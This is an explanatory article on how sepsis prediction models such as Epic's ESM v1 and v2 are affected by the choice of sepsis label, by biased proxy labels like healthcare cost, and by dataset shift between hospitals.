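Of the labels used for sepsis, billing codes miss the most cases. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* (Mellhammar, Wollter and colleagues, 2023) compared codes with a review of 997 patient records in southern Sweden, weighted to represent all the region's hospitalizations in 2019. Reviewers found sepsis in 4.1 percent of hospitalizations, but only 1.0 percent had a code for it. They confirmed sepsis in 84 percent of the coded cases. A model trained on such codes would therefore learn from mostly genuine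 cases, but it would also learn to treat many septic patients as if they didn't have sepsis.

The coded patients may also be unusually sick. Among those with the most specific sepsis codes, 29 percent died within 30 days, compared with 16 percent of all the patients reviewers identified.

Coding habits also change over time. *Sepsis in silico* reports that sepsis codes became more common in the United States before 2017 while codes for the underlying infections held steady or declined, possibly because of greater awareness and financial incentives. By contrast, *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that between 2009 and 2018, sepsis rose by 2.8 percent a year when measured with clinical data but fell by 4.0 percent a year when measured with explicit sepsis codes.

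Medicare uses the SEP-1 measure to judge hospitals' sepsis care. Staff select up to 20 patients a month who have sepsis codes and check their charts against the SEP-1 criteria, according to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*. Official SEP-1 figures therefore leave out septic patients without a code. Researchers who test a model usually avoid this problem by applying a version of the criteria to every patient's record.

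The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across hospitals. It requires four days of antibiotics, which excludes many patients whose doctors suspected an infection and then ruled it out. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* puts both its sensitivity and its positive predictive value at 70 percent. The definition counts failure of the circulation or lungs only if the patient receives treatment for it, such as drugs to raise blood pressure. A frail patient who declines intensive care can die of sepsis without meeting either criterion.

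Physician review comes closest to a reference standard, but it is slow, and reviewers need detailed rules to agree more often than the physicians in Rhee and colleagues' survey did. Reviewers also depend on what the clinicians recorded. Mellhammar and colleagues assumed that any measurement missing from the days around the illness was normal. This is common and practical, but it means that a patient whose doctor never ordered a kidney test counts as having healthy kidneys.

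Two studies can use different labels even if both cite Sepsis-3. Boussina and colleagues required at least four days of intravenous antibiotics in their San Diego study, while the four-system test of ESM v2 required two doses. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for surgical patients, describes a model that its developers trained on diagnosis codes and then tested at another hospital against Sepsis-3. Its AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782, and some of that drop may come from the change of label rather than the change of hospital.

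### When sepsis begins

The label also determines whether an alert counts as early. Suppose a patient has a fever and a fast pulse at 9 a.m. At 10 a.m. the doctor notes possible pneumonia and orders a blood culture, and at 11 a.m. the patient receives antibiotics. At 2 p.m. a blood test shows the patient's kidneys are failing.

Suppose a doctor orders a culture at 10:00 a.m. for a patient who does not meet the criteria for both infection and organ dysfunction until 2:00 p.m. Some studies would date the onset of sepsis to 10:00, while others, including *FedSepsis*, would date it to 2:00, even though both groups use Sepsis-3. The same alert at noon would be two hours late in the first group and two hours early in the second.

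Neither time is necessarily when the illness began. The kidneys may have started to fail well before anyone took blood, and the culture order marks when the doctor began to suspect an infection.

### One model, three labels

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested one model against three sepsis labels to measure how much the choice of label matters. The model was ESM v2, which predicts Sepsis-3 instead of the billing codes that Epic used for ESM v1. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, then tested it on 198,494 encounters at the system's nine Boston-area hospitals from March through August 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model's alerts could not influence who received cultures or antibiotics.

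| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 6.8% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time before onset | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 when only the label changed, which is more than the difference between the trained model eCART and the paper score NEWS in the Yale New Haven comparison. A hospital comparing two vendors' AUROCs could easily mistake a difference in labels for a difference in quality.

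The model performed best on SEP-1, although it was trained to predict Sepsis-3. This is probably because SEP-1 requires at least two abnormal results among temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count, which are easy to detect. But the model's positive predictive value was highest for Sepsis-3, which classified more than twice as many patients as having sepsis.

The table's third row better indicates how the model would perform on patients sick enough to stay in the hospital. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Only 6 of those 135,163 visits met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, since few people who need four days of antibiotics for a serious infection are sent home from the emergency department. Including so many low-risk visits raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the model's AUROC for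 Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

Labels may also help explain why ESM v1 did well in some tests. Dutta and colleagues cite a test in which the model had an AUROC of 0.83 against diagnosis codes, the kind of label Epic had trained it on. In the 2021 Michigan test, which used a stricter label, its AUROC was 0.63. The two tests were at different hospitals, so the label may not account for the whole gap.

Dutta and colleagues then repeated their test without the scores that came after clinicians' first orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC didn't fall for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event, and fell slightly for SEP-1. For Sepsis-3, this result partly follows from how the label was defined. The researchers dated onset from the first culture or antibiotic and had already excluded septic patients' scores after onset, which left few scores for the new filter to remove.

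Lactate orders are a harder test, because clinicians often order lactate before anything else. Counting only the scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model's performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. That is too generous for a drop of 0.14, though 0.75 is still far better than chance. The drop may also reflect a change in which patients the test included. The same restriction raised another measure, which summarizes PPV across thresholds, from 0.24 to 0.38, as one would expect if a larger share of the remaining patients had sepsis.

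### Accurate predictions that come too late

A lead time of 3.4 hours is useful only if the labeled onset of sepsis is near the time when treatment should start. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* by surveying 153 clinicians at three medical centers. The clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

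Suppose clinicians would want to start a patient on antibiotics at 11:00 a.m., but the label dates sepsis to 6:00 p.m. If a model alerts at 3:00 p.m., researchers would count the alert as a success because it comes three hours before the labeled onset, even though it comes four hours after clinicians would have wanted to start treatment.

Training can delay a model's alerts in the same way. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses a public dataset from a 2019 competition, which labels a septic patient's hours as negative until six hours before onset and positive from then on. If onset is at 6:00 p.m., a high score at 11:00 a.m. counts as an error, and training adjusts the model to avoid it. The model would learn to give low scores at the time when, on average, the surveyed clinicians would have started treatment.

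The seven-hour figure comes from a survey about eight patients who all had sepsis, so it can't show how many people without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated just as early. Someone reading a written case about a possible infection may also act sooner than a doctor with 15 other patients. But hospital records from Michigan also show clinicians acting early, usually ordering a test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

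A better label for an early warning system might be the time when a panel of clinicians, looking back at the case, would have wanted to start treatment. The panel would also need to review patients without sepsis, and its members would probably disagree about many of them. Even so, this label would be closer to the decision the alert is supposed to help with.

### When nobody treats the patient

*Trends in the incidence and outcome of sepsis* shows how many patients are excluded at each step when a sepsis label requires cultures and antibiotics. Of 50.5 million hospital inpatients in Japan between 2010 and 2017, 4.6 million had a blood culture. Of those, 3.4 million received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died. The researchers counted the 2.0 million of them who also had organ dysfunction as having sepsis.

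Most of the 46 million patients without a blood culture surely had no serious infection. But if any of them had sepsis, this method could not have counted them, and a model's correct alert for one of them would count as a false alarm.

Any comparison that uses clinicians' own treatment decisions as the label gives them an advantage. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis. Clinicians treat 80 of them and miss 20. A model flags 70 of the 80 treated patients and 15 of the 20 missed ones, along with 100 patients who don't have sepsis.

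| | Measured against the illness | Measured against a treatment-based label |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| Model's sensitivity | 85% | 88% |
| Model's PPV | 46% | 38% |

The model finds more septic patients than the clinicians do, but it looks worse than they do because the label leaves out every septic patient they missed. The clinicians' sensitivity is therefore 100 percent by definition, and the 15 patients who would have benefited most from an alert are counted as the model's errors.

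Overtreatment can also bias the comparison in clinicians' favor. If a doctor gives antibiotics to a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason, the patient may meet the label's definition of sepsis. The comparison then counts the doctor's mistake as a correct diagnosis and a low score from the model as a missed case.

Nobody knows how large these effects are. Clinicians often give antibiotics before they are sure, so the label includes some doubtful cases. In Minneapolis, most of the septic patients whom physicians initially missed still received antibiotics promptly. The advantage also goes mainly to the clinicians who order the treatment. The Stockholm ambulance crews did poorly when judged by a Sepsis-3 label, which depended on what doctors did after the handover.

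The same problem makes the evidence against ESM v1 hard to interpret, because some of its false alarms may have been septic patients whom everyone missed. There is little reason to think that counting these patients correctly would show the model to be accurate, since it ranked known septic patients so poorly before clinicians acted, but that possibility cannot be ruled out with a label based on treatment.

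### Health costs in place of health needs

A clear case of a failed proxy label comes from outside sepsis care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

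The programs were meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sicker people generally need more care and insurers record every payment.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the program. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

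The algorithm predicted its label, cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of risk, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A test that compared predicted with actual costs would have shown little sign of bias.

The algorithm was biased because it treated lower spending as a sign of lower need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transportation, time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

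To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the program's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model rated highest-risk.

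| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences in accuracy were modest compared with the change in who was selected. Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also made predictions of total costs somewhat less accurate, which would matter to an insurer mainly trying to find expensive patients.

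The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had a combined 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the type of model.

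The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. A condition enters the record only if someone diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses. If the Black patients in this study had more undiagnosed illnesses, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one.

### What doctors did with the cost score

Doctors could correct the algorithm. When a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the system showed the patient's primary care doctor information from health records and insurance claims, and asked the doctor to consider the patient for the program. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3 percent of the sample, with groups of the same size selected by simple rules.

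| How patients were chosen | Black patients in the group | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

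The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the effect. The difference between actual enrollment and random choice was well within what chance could produce (P = 0.83), and the enrolled patients were no sicker than a random group with similar scores. The third row shows that the records contained enough information to do much better, even among patients whom the algorithm had scored similarly.

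The study still does not test doctors' judgment, because nobody asked the doctors to rate each patient's health or predict who would benefit, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without the score. Enrollment also depended on factors the simulated rules left out, such as which clinic a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. A doctor might reasonably have passed over a very sick patient who already had good support. The study does show that giving a doctor the final decision was not enough to make up for a badly chosen label.

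### How to judge a label

A hospital can look for this kind of failure before it buys a model. It should write down what it wants to know (the target), the label, and every step from the target to the label. At each step, it should ask which patients drop out, which are included by mistake, and how much time passes.

A sepsis alert might be meant to identify patients who would benefit from antibiotics now. Under Sepsis-3, such a patient is labeled septic only after someone suspects an infection, orders a culture, gives antibiotics and runs the tests that reveal organ dysfunction. Patients can go unlabeled if any of these steps is missed, and the later steps may come hours after treatment should have started. Patients with organ failure from another cause can be labeled septic by mistake.

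Deterioration scores often use transfer to intensive care as their label. A transfer requires a doctor's request, a free bed and a patient who wants intensive treatment. If the unit is full, a patient can get much worse on the ward without counting as a case. If a nurse's early call leads to treatment that prevents the transfer, an accurate warning from the score counts as a false alarm.

The hospital can then check where the target and label are most likely to differ. Physicians who can't see the scores could review a random sample of high-scoring patients who did not meet the label, mixed with low-scoring patients. That would show how many of the apparent false alarms were cases the label missed. Retesting the model against a second label, as Dutta and colleagues did, would show how far its accuracy depends on the first. The hospital could also compare the health of different groups of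 patients at the same score, using measurements not used in the label. This could reveal a gap like the one in the cost algorithm, which a test against the algorithm's own label did not detect.

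## Differences between the hospitals where a model was built and used

Even a model with a well-chosen label can lose accuracy at a new hospital. The patients there may be sicker, or the laboratory may use different tests. Dataset shift is any such difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Epic built ESM v1 on patients from only three organizations, and hundreds of hospitals then used it on their own patients.

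### Four kinds of dataset shift

Let X be everything in a patient's record, such as age, pulse and test results, and let Y be 1 if the patient has sepsis and 0 if not. A risk model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of sepsis given the record. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists many events that can make this estimate wrong, and its supplement gives details. Most of the examples below come from the paper and its supplement.

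| What changes | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| The patients, P(X) | An urban hospital acquires rural primary care practices and begins admitting their patients |
| How common the outcome is, P(Y) | Sepsis occurs in 7.1 percent of visits at one health system and 2.2 percent at another |
| The link between signs and outcome, P(Y\|X) | COVID-19 arrives, and a fever is no longer as strong a sign of bacterial sepsis |
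| Measurement or recording | An intensive care unit changes its data software, which stores the same measurements differently, and a model that predicts death suddenly loses accuracy |

Several of these changes usually happen together. The overall rate of sepsis depends on both the patients and their individual risks:

P(Y = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x) × P(X = x)

If a hospital starts admitting older people, sepsis becomes more common there even if the risk at each age stays the same. A model that includes age can account for this if its training data included enough older patients. A change in P(Y|X), the probability of sepsis given a patient's characteristics, is harder to handle because the model's weights no longer match how those characteristics relate to risk.

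A change in how hospitals record an illness can look like a change in the illness itself. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study which found that diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, while the reported death rate fell. Hospitals had probably begun to code milder cases. Finlayson and colleagues also cite an algorithm for predicting the course of rheumatoid arthritis. It had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The two hospitals probably differed in more than their patients, so we can't attribute the drop to one cause.

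### The same alert where sepsis is less common

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 88 percent at two hospitals. Sepsis occurs in 7.1 percent of patients at the first and 2.2 percent at the second, the highest and lowest rates among the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested ESM v2. For every 10,000 patients, the alerts would break down as follows:

| | 7.1% have sepsis | 2.2% have sepsis |
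|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 426 of 710 | 132 of 220 |
| Other patients flagged | 1,115 of 9,290 | 1,174 of 9,780 |
| All alerts | 1,541 | 1,306 |
| PPV | 28% | 10% |

Staff at the second hospital would receive nearly as many alerts but find fewer than a third as many septic patients. They would get about nine false alarms for each correct alert, compared with fewer than three at the first hospital. A nurse who moved from the first hospital to the second could reasonably conclude that the software had become worse, although its sensitivity and specificity were the same.

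Predicted risks would also need correcting. If septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do the patients without sepsis, the correction multiplies each patient's odds by a constant:

new odds = old odds × (odds of sepsis at new hospital ÷ odds of sepsis at old hospital)

A patient with a 20 percent risk of sepsis at the first hospital has odds of 0.25. The overall odds of sepsis are 0.0764 at that hospital and 0.0225 at the second, so the same patient's odds at the second would be about 0.074, a risk of 7 percent. A model that still reported 20 percent would overstate the risk almost threefold.

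The model would need a specificity of about 96.5 percent to keep a PPV of 28 percent at the second hospital without losing sensitivity. That may be achievable, because a hospital with little sepsis may also have many patients who are easy to tell apart from septic ones. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where 2.2 percent of visits involved sepsis, ESM v2 had a specificity of 96 percent.

### Why AUROC falls when patients are more alike

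A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect the AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Doubling the number of septic patients, for example, wouldn't change the AUROC if their scores had the same distribution. The AUROC does depend on the mix of patients without sepsis.

Imagine a model that ranks a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle 98 percent of the time, but above someone with severe heart failure only 70 percent of the time. If w is the share of patients without sepsis who have minor problems, and the rest resemble the heart failure patient, then:

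AUROC = w × 0.98 + (1 − w) × 0.70

The AUROC is 0.92 in an emergency department where 80 percent of the patients without sepsis have minor problems, and 0.76 on a ward where only 20 percent do. A patient would get the same score in either place, and the model distinguishes sepsis from heart failure equally well in both.

This explains much of the difference Dutta and colleagues found in Boston, where ESM v2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. It also means a low AUROC on a difficult ward doesn't show that clinicians there judge better than the model, because they have to distinguish between the same similar-looking patients and may be less accurate too.

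### ESM v1 at nine hospitals

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examined ESM v1 at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 through June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Someone receiving chemotherapy, for example, may have an abnormal white cell count and a fast pulse without having sepsis.

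Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from the researchers. The table lists them from the lowest sepsis rate to the highest.

| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The link between AUROC and the rate of sepsis depends heavily on hospitals A and B, and there is little pattern among the other seven. For example, hospital E had more sepsis than hospital H but a much higher AUROC. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses, which tend to occur together at large referral centers.

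Differences in patient mix can't fully explain the model's poor performance, since even its best results at these hospitals were worse than Epic's own figures. The hospitals shared a network, so their software and procedures were probably more alike than those of unrelated hospitals, but the results still ranged from nearly useless to mediocre.

Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may be less common. This is reasonable advice about ranking patients, but a lower rate of sepsis also reduces the PPV, so staff there would benefit only if the gain in specificity outweighed the loss from having fewer cases.

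### The first weeks of COVID-19

The University of Michigan turned off its ESM v1 alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined whether other hospitals had the same problem. It counted alerts in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and including at most one alert per patient per day.

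| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which removed many healthier patients and so raised the share of patients with an alert. But even if none of the roughly 3,500 patients no longer in the hospitals would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have put that share at 14 percent. The rest of the rise, to 21 percent, must have come from patients with higher scores than earlier patients had.

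It is less clear whether these alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that turned the model off, call them spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The alert counts can't confirm this because Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of those flagged may have been in real danger. COVID-19 can also itself cause sepsis. But an accurate alert could still have prompted the wrong response, since many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

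The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller ones had mixed results. Not every model lost accuracy during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two hospitals from 2018 to 2021, and their AUROCs barely changed. For sepsis, they averaged 0.96 at one hospital and 0.98 at the other. But the researchers evaluated the predictions at the end of each hospital stay, when the record also contains the results of treatment, so the stable accuracy doesn't show that an early warning would have been equally stable.

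### How much accuracy models usually lose

Most prediction models do somewhat worse on new patients. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* gives a base rate for this drop from a Tufts registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models, 58 percent of which had never been externally validated. For the rest, the researchers compared the AUROC in each external validation with the original AUROC and rated how closely the new patients resembled the original ones.

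The percentages below apply to the part of the AUROC above 0.5, since random guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows how the median change would affect a model with an initial AUROC of 0.80.

| New patients compared with the original ones | Median change | An AUROC of 0.80 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related | −3.7% | 0.79 |
| Related | −9.0% | 0.77 |
| Distantly related | −17.2% | 0.75 |

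Accuracy held steady or improved in a quarter of the tests on distantly related patients, and fell by at least 42 percent in another quarter. By the same measure, ESM v1 lost between 42 and 55 percent, falling from Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 to a pooled 0.65 in outside tests. That would put it in or at the edge of the worst quarter of those tests, even though American hospitals using the same record software aren't an especially distant setting. Ordinary differences between hospitals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss. The change of label between Epic's tests and the outside ones probably contributed, as did the loss of information from clinicians' orders. The comparison is rough, because heart attacks and deaths are easier to define than sepsis.

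The Tufts team also tested 108 of the models on data from clinical trials. The losses were much larger there, with a median of 30 percent for related patients and 55 percent for distantly related ones. Trials admit patients by strict criteria, so the patients are more alike. To separate this effect from real errors in the models, the researchers calculated the AUROC each model would have had on the new patients if its predicted risks had been correct. The models fell short of that figure by 11 percent for related patients and 33 percent for distantly related ones. The narrower mix of patients therefore explained a good part of the loss, but the models were also less valid for the new patients.

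Some of the loss attributed to dataset shift may be due to original performance figures that were too high. The researchers rated 95 percent of the 556 models they assessed as having a high risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in how developers selected patients, defined outcomes or analyzed data. The median loss was 12 percent for those models and 0.9 percent for those with a low risk of bias, although only 20 models were in the low-risk group.

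Calibration was poor regardless of how similar the patients were to those used to build the model. The typical error in a predicted risk was half the average risk. Adjusting a model's intercept, the constant b₀ in a logistic regression, corrects risks that are all too high or all too low. In the Tufts tests, this prevented harmful decisions when the decision threshold equaled the average risk. At thresholds of half or twice the average risk, the researchers also had to adjust the slope, which spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. A hospital can make both adjustments using its own past patients. Neither adjustment changes the order in which the model ranks patients, so neither could have improved ESM v1's AUROC.

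### A sepsis model that traveled well

Duke University trained Sepsis Watch, a recurrent neural network (a type of model suited to data that arrive over time), on hospital records from October 2014 to December 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it at Summa Health in Ohio, which serves urban, suburban and rural areas. The test covered 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021, and 3.4 percent involved sepsis. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites, compared with 0.88 on Duke patients held back from training and 0.94 on later Duke patients.

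The model thus kept its accuracy in another state, at a community health system, during a pandemic and more than four years after its training data ended. Moving a model to a new hospital doesn't always ruin it. But several features of this test made a high AUROC easier to reach than in the tests of ESM v1.

The most important difference is the mix of patients. Valan and colleagues included every adult emergency visit that lasted at least an hour, and two of the four departments weren't attached to a hospital. Many visitors to such departments have minor problems that no one would confuse with sepsis. A high AUROC can be misleading in this setting. The model's AUROC was highest at Green, one of the standalone departments, at 0.960. Yet when the researchers set each site's threshold to give a PPV of 20 percent, the model caught only 27 percent of sepsis cases at Green, compared with 76 percent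 at the main hospital in Akron, where the AUROC was 0.919.

The label also helped. Valan and colleagues used Duke's earlier definition of sepsis, which requires two SIRS signs, a blood culture order and evidence of organ damage. In Boston, ESM v2 likewise had its highest AUROC on the label that required SIRS signs. Like most sepsis labels, Duke's leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected. The model's inputs include the drugs staff have given, so some of its accuracy could come from treatment already under way. The researchers also excluded patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival.

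Most of the researchers work at Duke, so the test wasn't independent. They also didn't run ESM v1 on the same patients, so comparing Summa's 0.92 with Michigan's 0.63 would mix differences between the models with differences in patients and labels. Testing the model on only the Summa patients sick enough to be admitted would show how much of its success carries over to the harder task.

Still, the model performed respectably. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases at each site, the PPV was between 16 and 24 percent, and correct alerts came an average of 3.4 to 4.9 hours before patients met the definition. Summa got its results without adjusting the model to its own patients. Valan and colleagues also describe earlier work by Moor and colleagues, who combined predictions from models trained on several data sets. The AUROC was 0.84 on patients from the same sources as the training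 data and 0.76 on outside patients. Tuning on a small amount of local data improved the outside result but didn't close the gap.

### When alerts change the data

A model can also cause dataset shift at the hospital where it runs. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis with ordinary care, and misses another 20 who would develop it. The table shows what a later test would find if staff didn't see the alerts, and under two possible responses if they did.

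| Response to the alerts | Flagged patients who meet the label | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff don't see them | 30 of 100 | 30% | 60% |
| Early treatment prevents 10 cases | 20 of 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Extra cultures and antibiotics add 10 labels | 40 of 100 | 40% | 67% |

In the second row, the model looks worse because the alerts work. In the third, doctors respond to alerts by ordering cultures and antibiotics for patients whose organs are failing for other reasons. Those patients are then counted as sepsis cases, which makes the model look better even though it has helped no one. Both effects can occur in the same hospital, so the measured accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same.

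Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 test of ESM v2, which they ran while clinicians were receiving its alerts. Citing a 2025 article by Ansari, Baur and colleagues on monitoring models after release, they say the problem is well known and has no standard solution. They note that the rate of sepsis at their sites didn't change after the switch to ESM v2, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from ESM v1. This makes a large new distortion less likely, but it doesn't rule out one that had existed since the first version, or two opposite effects that canceled each other out.

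Retraining on such data can make the problem worse. If patients with a high lactate do well because alerts get them treated early, the retrained model may underestimate the danger of a high lactate. It would then give such patients lower scores, and staff would receive fewer of the alerts that had helped them.

Running a model silently, so that no clinician sees its scores, avoids these effects and measures accuracy more cleanly, but it poorly predicts how many alerts staff will get. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction in outcomes from using the model* (2020) points out that a real alert can change everything recorded afterward. A patient who would have triggered five silent alerts might trigger only one real one if a nurse responded to it and the patient improved.

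Once alerts are live, a hospital could check the model's calibration by looking only at patients who received ordinary care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (2022) shows that this can work under certain assumptions about how clinicians choose whom to treat. Roughly, among patients with the same recorded data, the choice must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. That is doubtful for sepsis. If doctors treat some patients early for looking gray and confused, and nobody records those signs, the patients left in the ordinary-care group are healthier than their records suggest, so the model will seem to overestimate risk. This check becomes less reliable as clinicians get better at noticing signs that are missing from the record.

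### What clinicians at the bedside can notice

Clinicians quickly notice when a model sends too many alerts. Michigan's nurses noticed within weeks, before anyone had measured a change in accuracy, and the hospital acted on their reports. Clinicians are also the first to know about changes in their own work. If an emergency department adds a lactate test to its standard orders for chest pain, the doctors there will know why lactate orders have doubled. A model that treats a lactate order as a sign of suspected sepsis will raise those patients' scores, and the clinicians will have good grounds to override it.

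A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see, because a missed case produces no alert. If a software update stopped lactate results from reaching the model, scores would fall and the ward would get fewer alerts, but nobody would complain. A doctor who treats 20 septic patients a year would expect alerts for 12 at 60 percent sensitivity and for 9 at 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital's data staff could find the fault in a day by checking how many lactate results the model received. Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospitals to monitor models' inputs and outputs as well as collect reports from clinicians.

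Calibration is also hard for clinicians to judge, because someone who has worked at only one hospital can't tell from experience that a score of 30 carries a different risk there than elsewhere.

Some shifts cause clinicians and models to make the same errors, usually because both rely on the same measurement or past experience. Older troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle, were positive almost exclusively in heart attacks. Newer, more sensitive tests can be positive in many other conditions, and Finlayson and colleagues cite a report on the trouble doctors had in adapting. A doctor who interpreted the new test by the old rule would have made the same mistake as a model trained on the old test. The first COVID-19 patients posed a similar problem, because doctors had no experience with the disease and models had no training data on it. Doctors could learn from colleagues within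 days, but a model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

Feedback from alerts can also be misleading. When a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient recovers without organ failure, the doctor can't tell whether the treatment worked or the patient never needed it. If the doctor concludes that the alert was false, and the hospital's records label the case the same way, later data will seem to confirm the mistake.

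A single override is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped working, because clinicians override many correct alerts too. A sudden rise in overrides across a hospital is stronger evidence. If nurses can reply to an alert that they suspect no infection, as they could in San Diego, the hospital could track the weekly share of alerts that get this reply and have someone review the charts when that share jumps.

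## What changed when the Epic sepsis model was rebuilt

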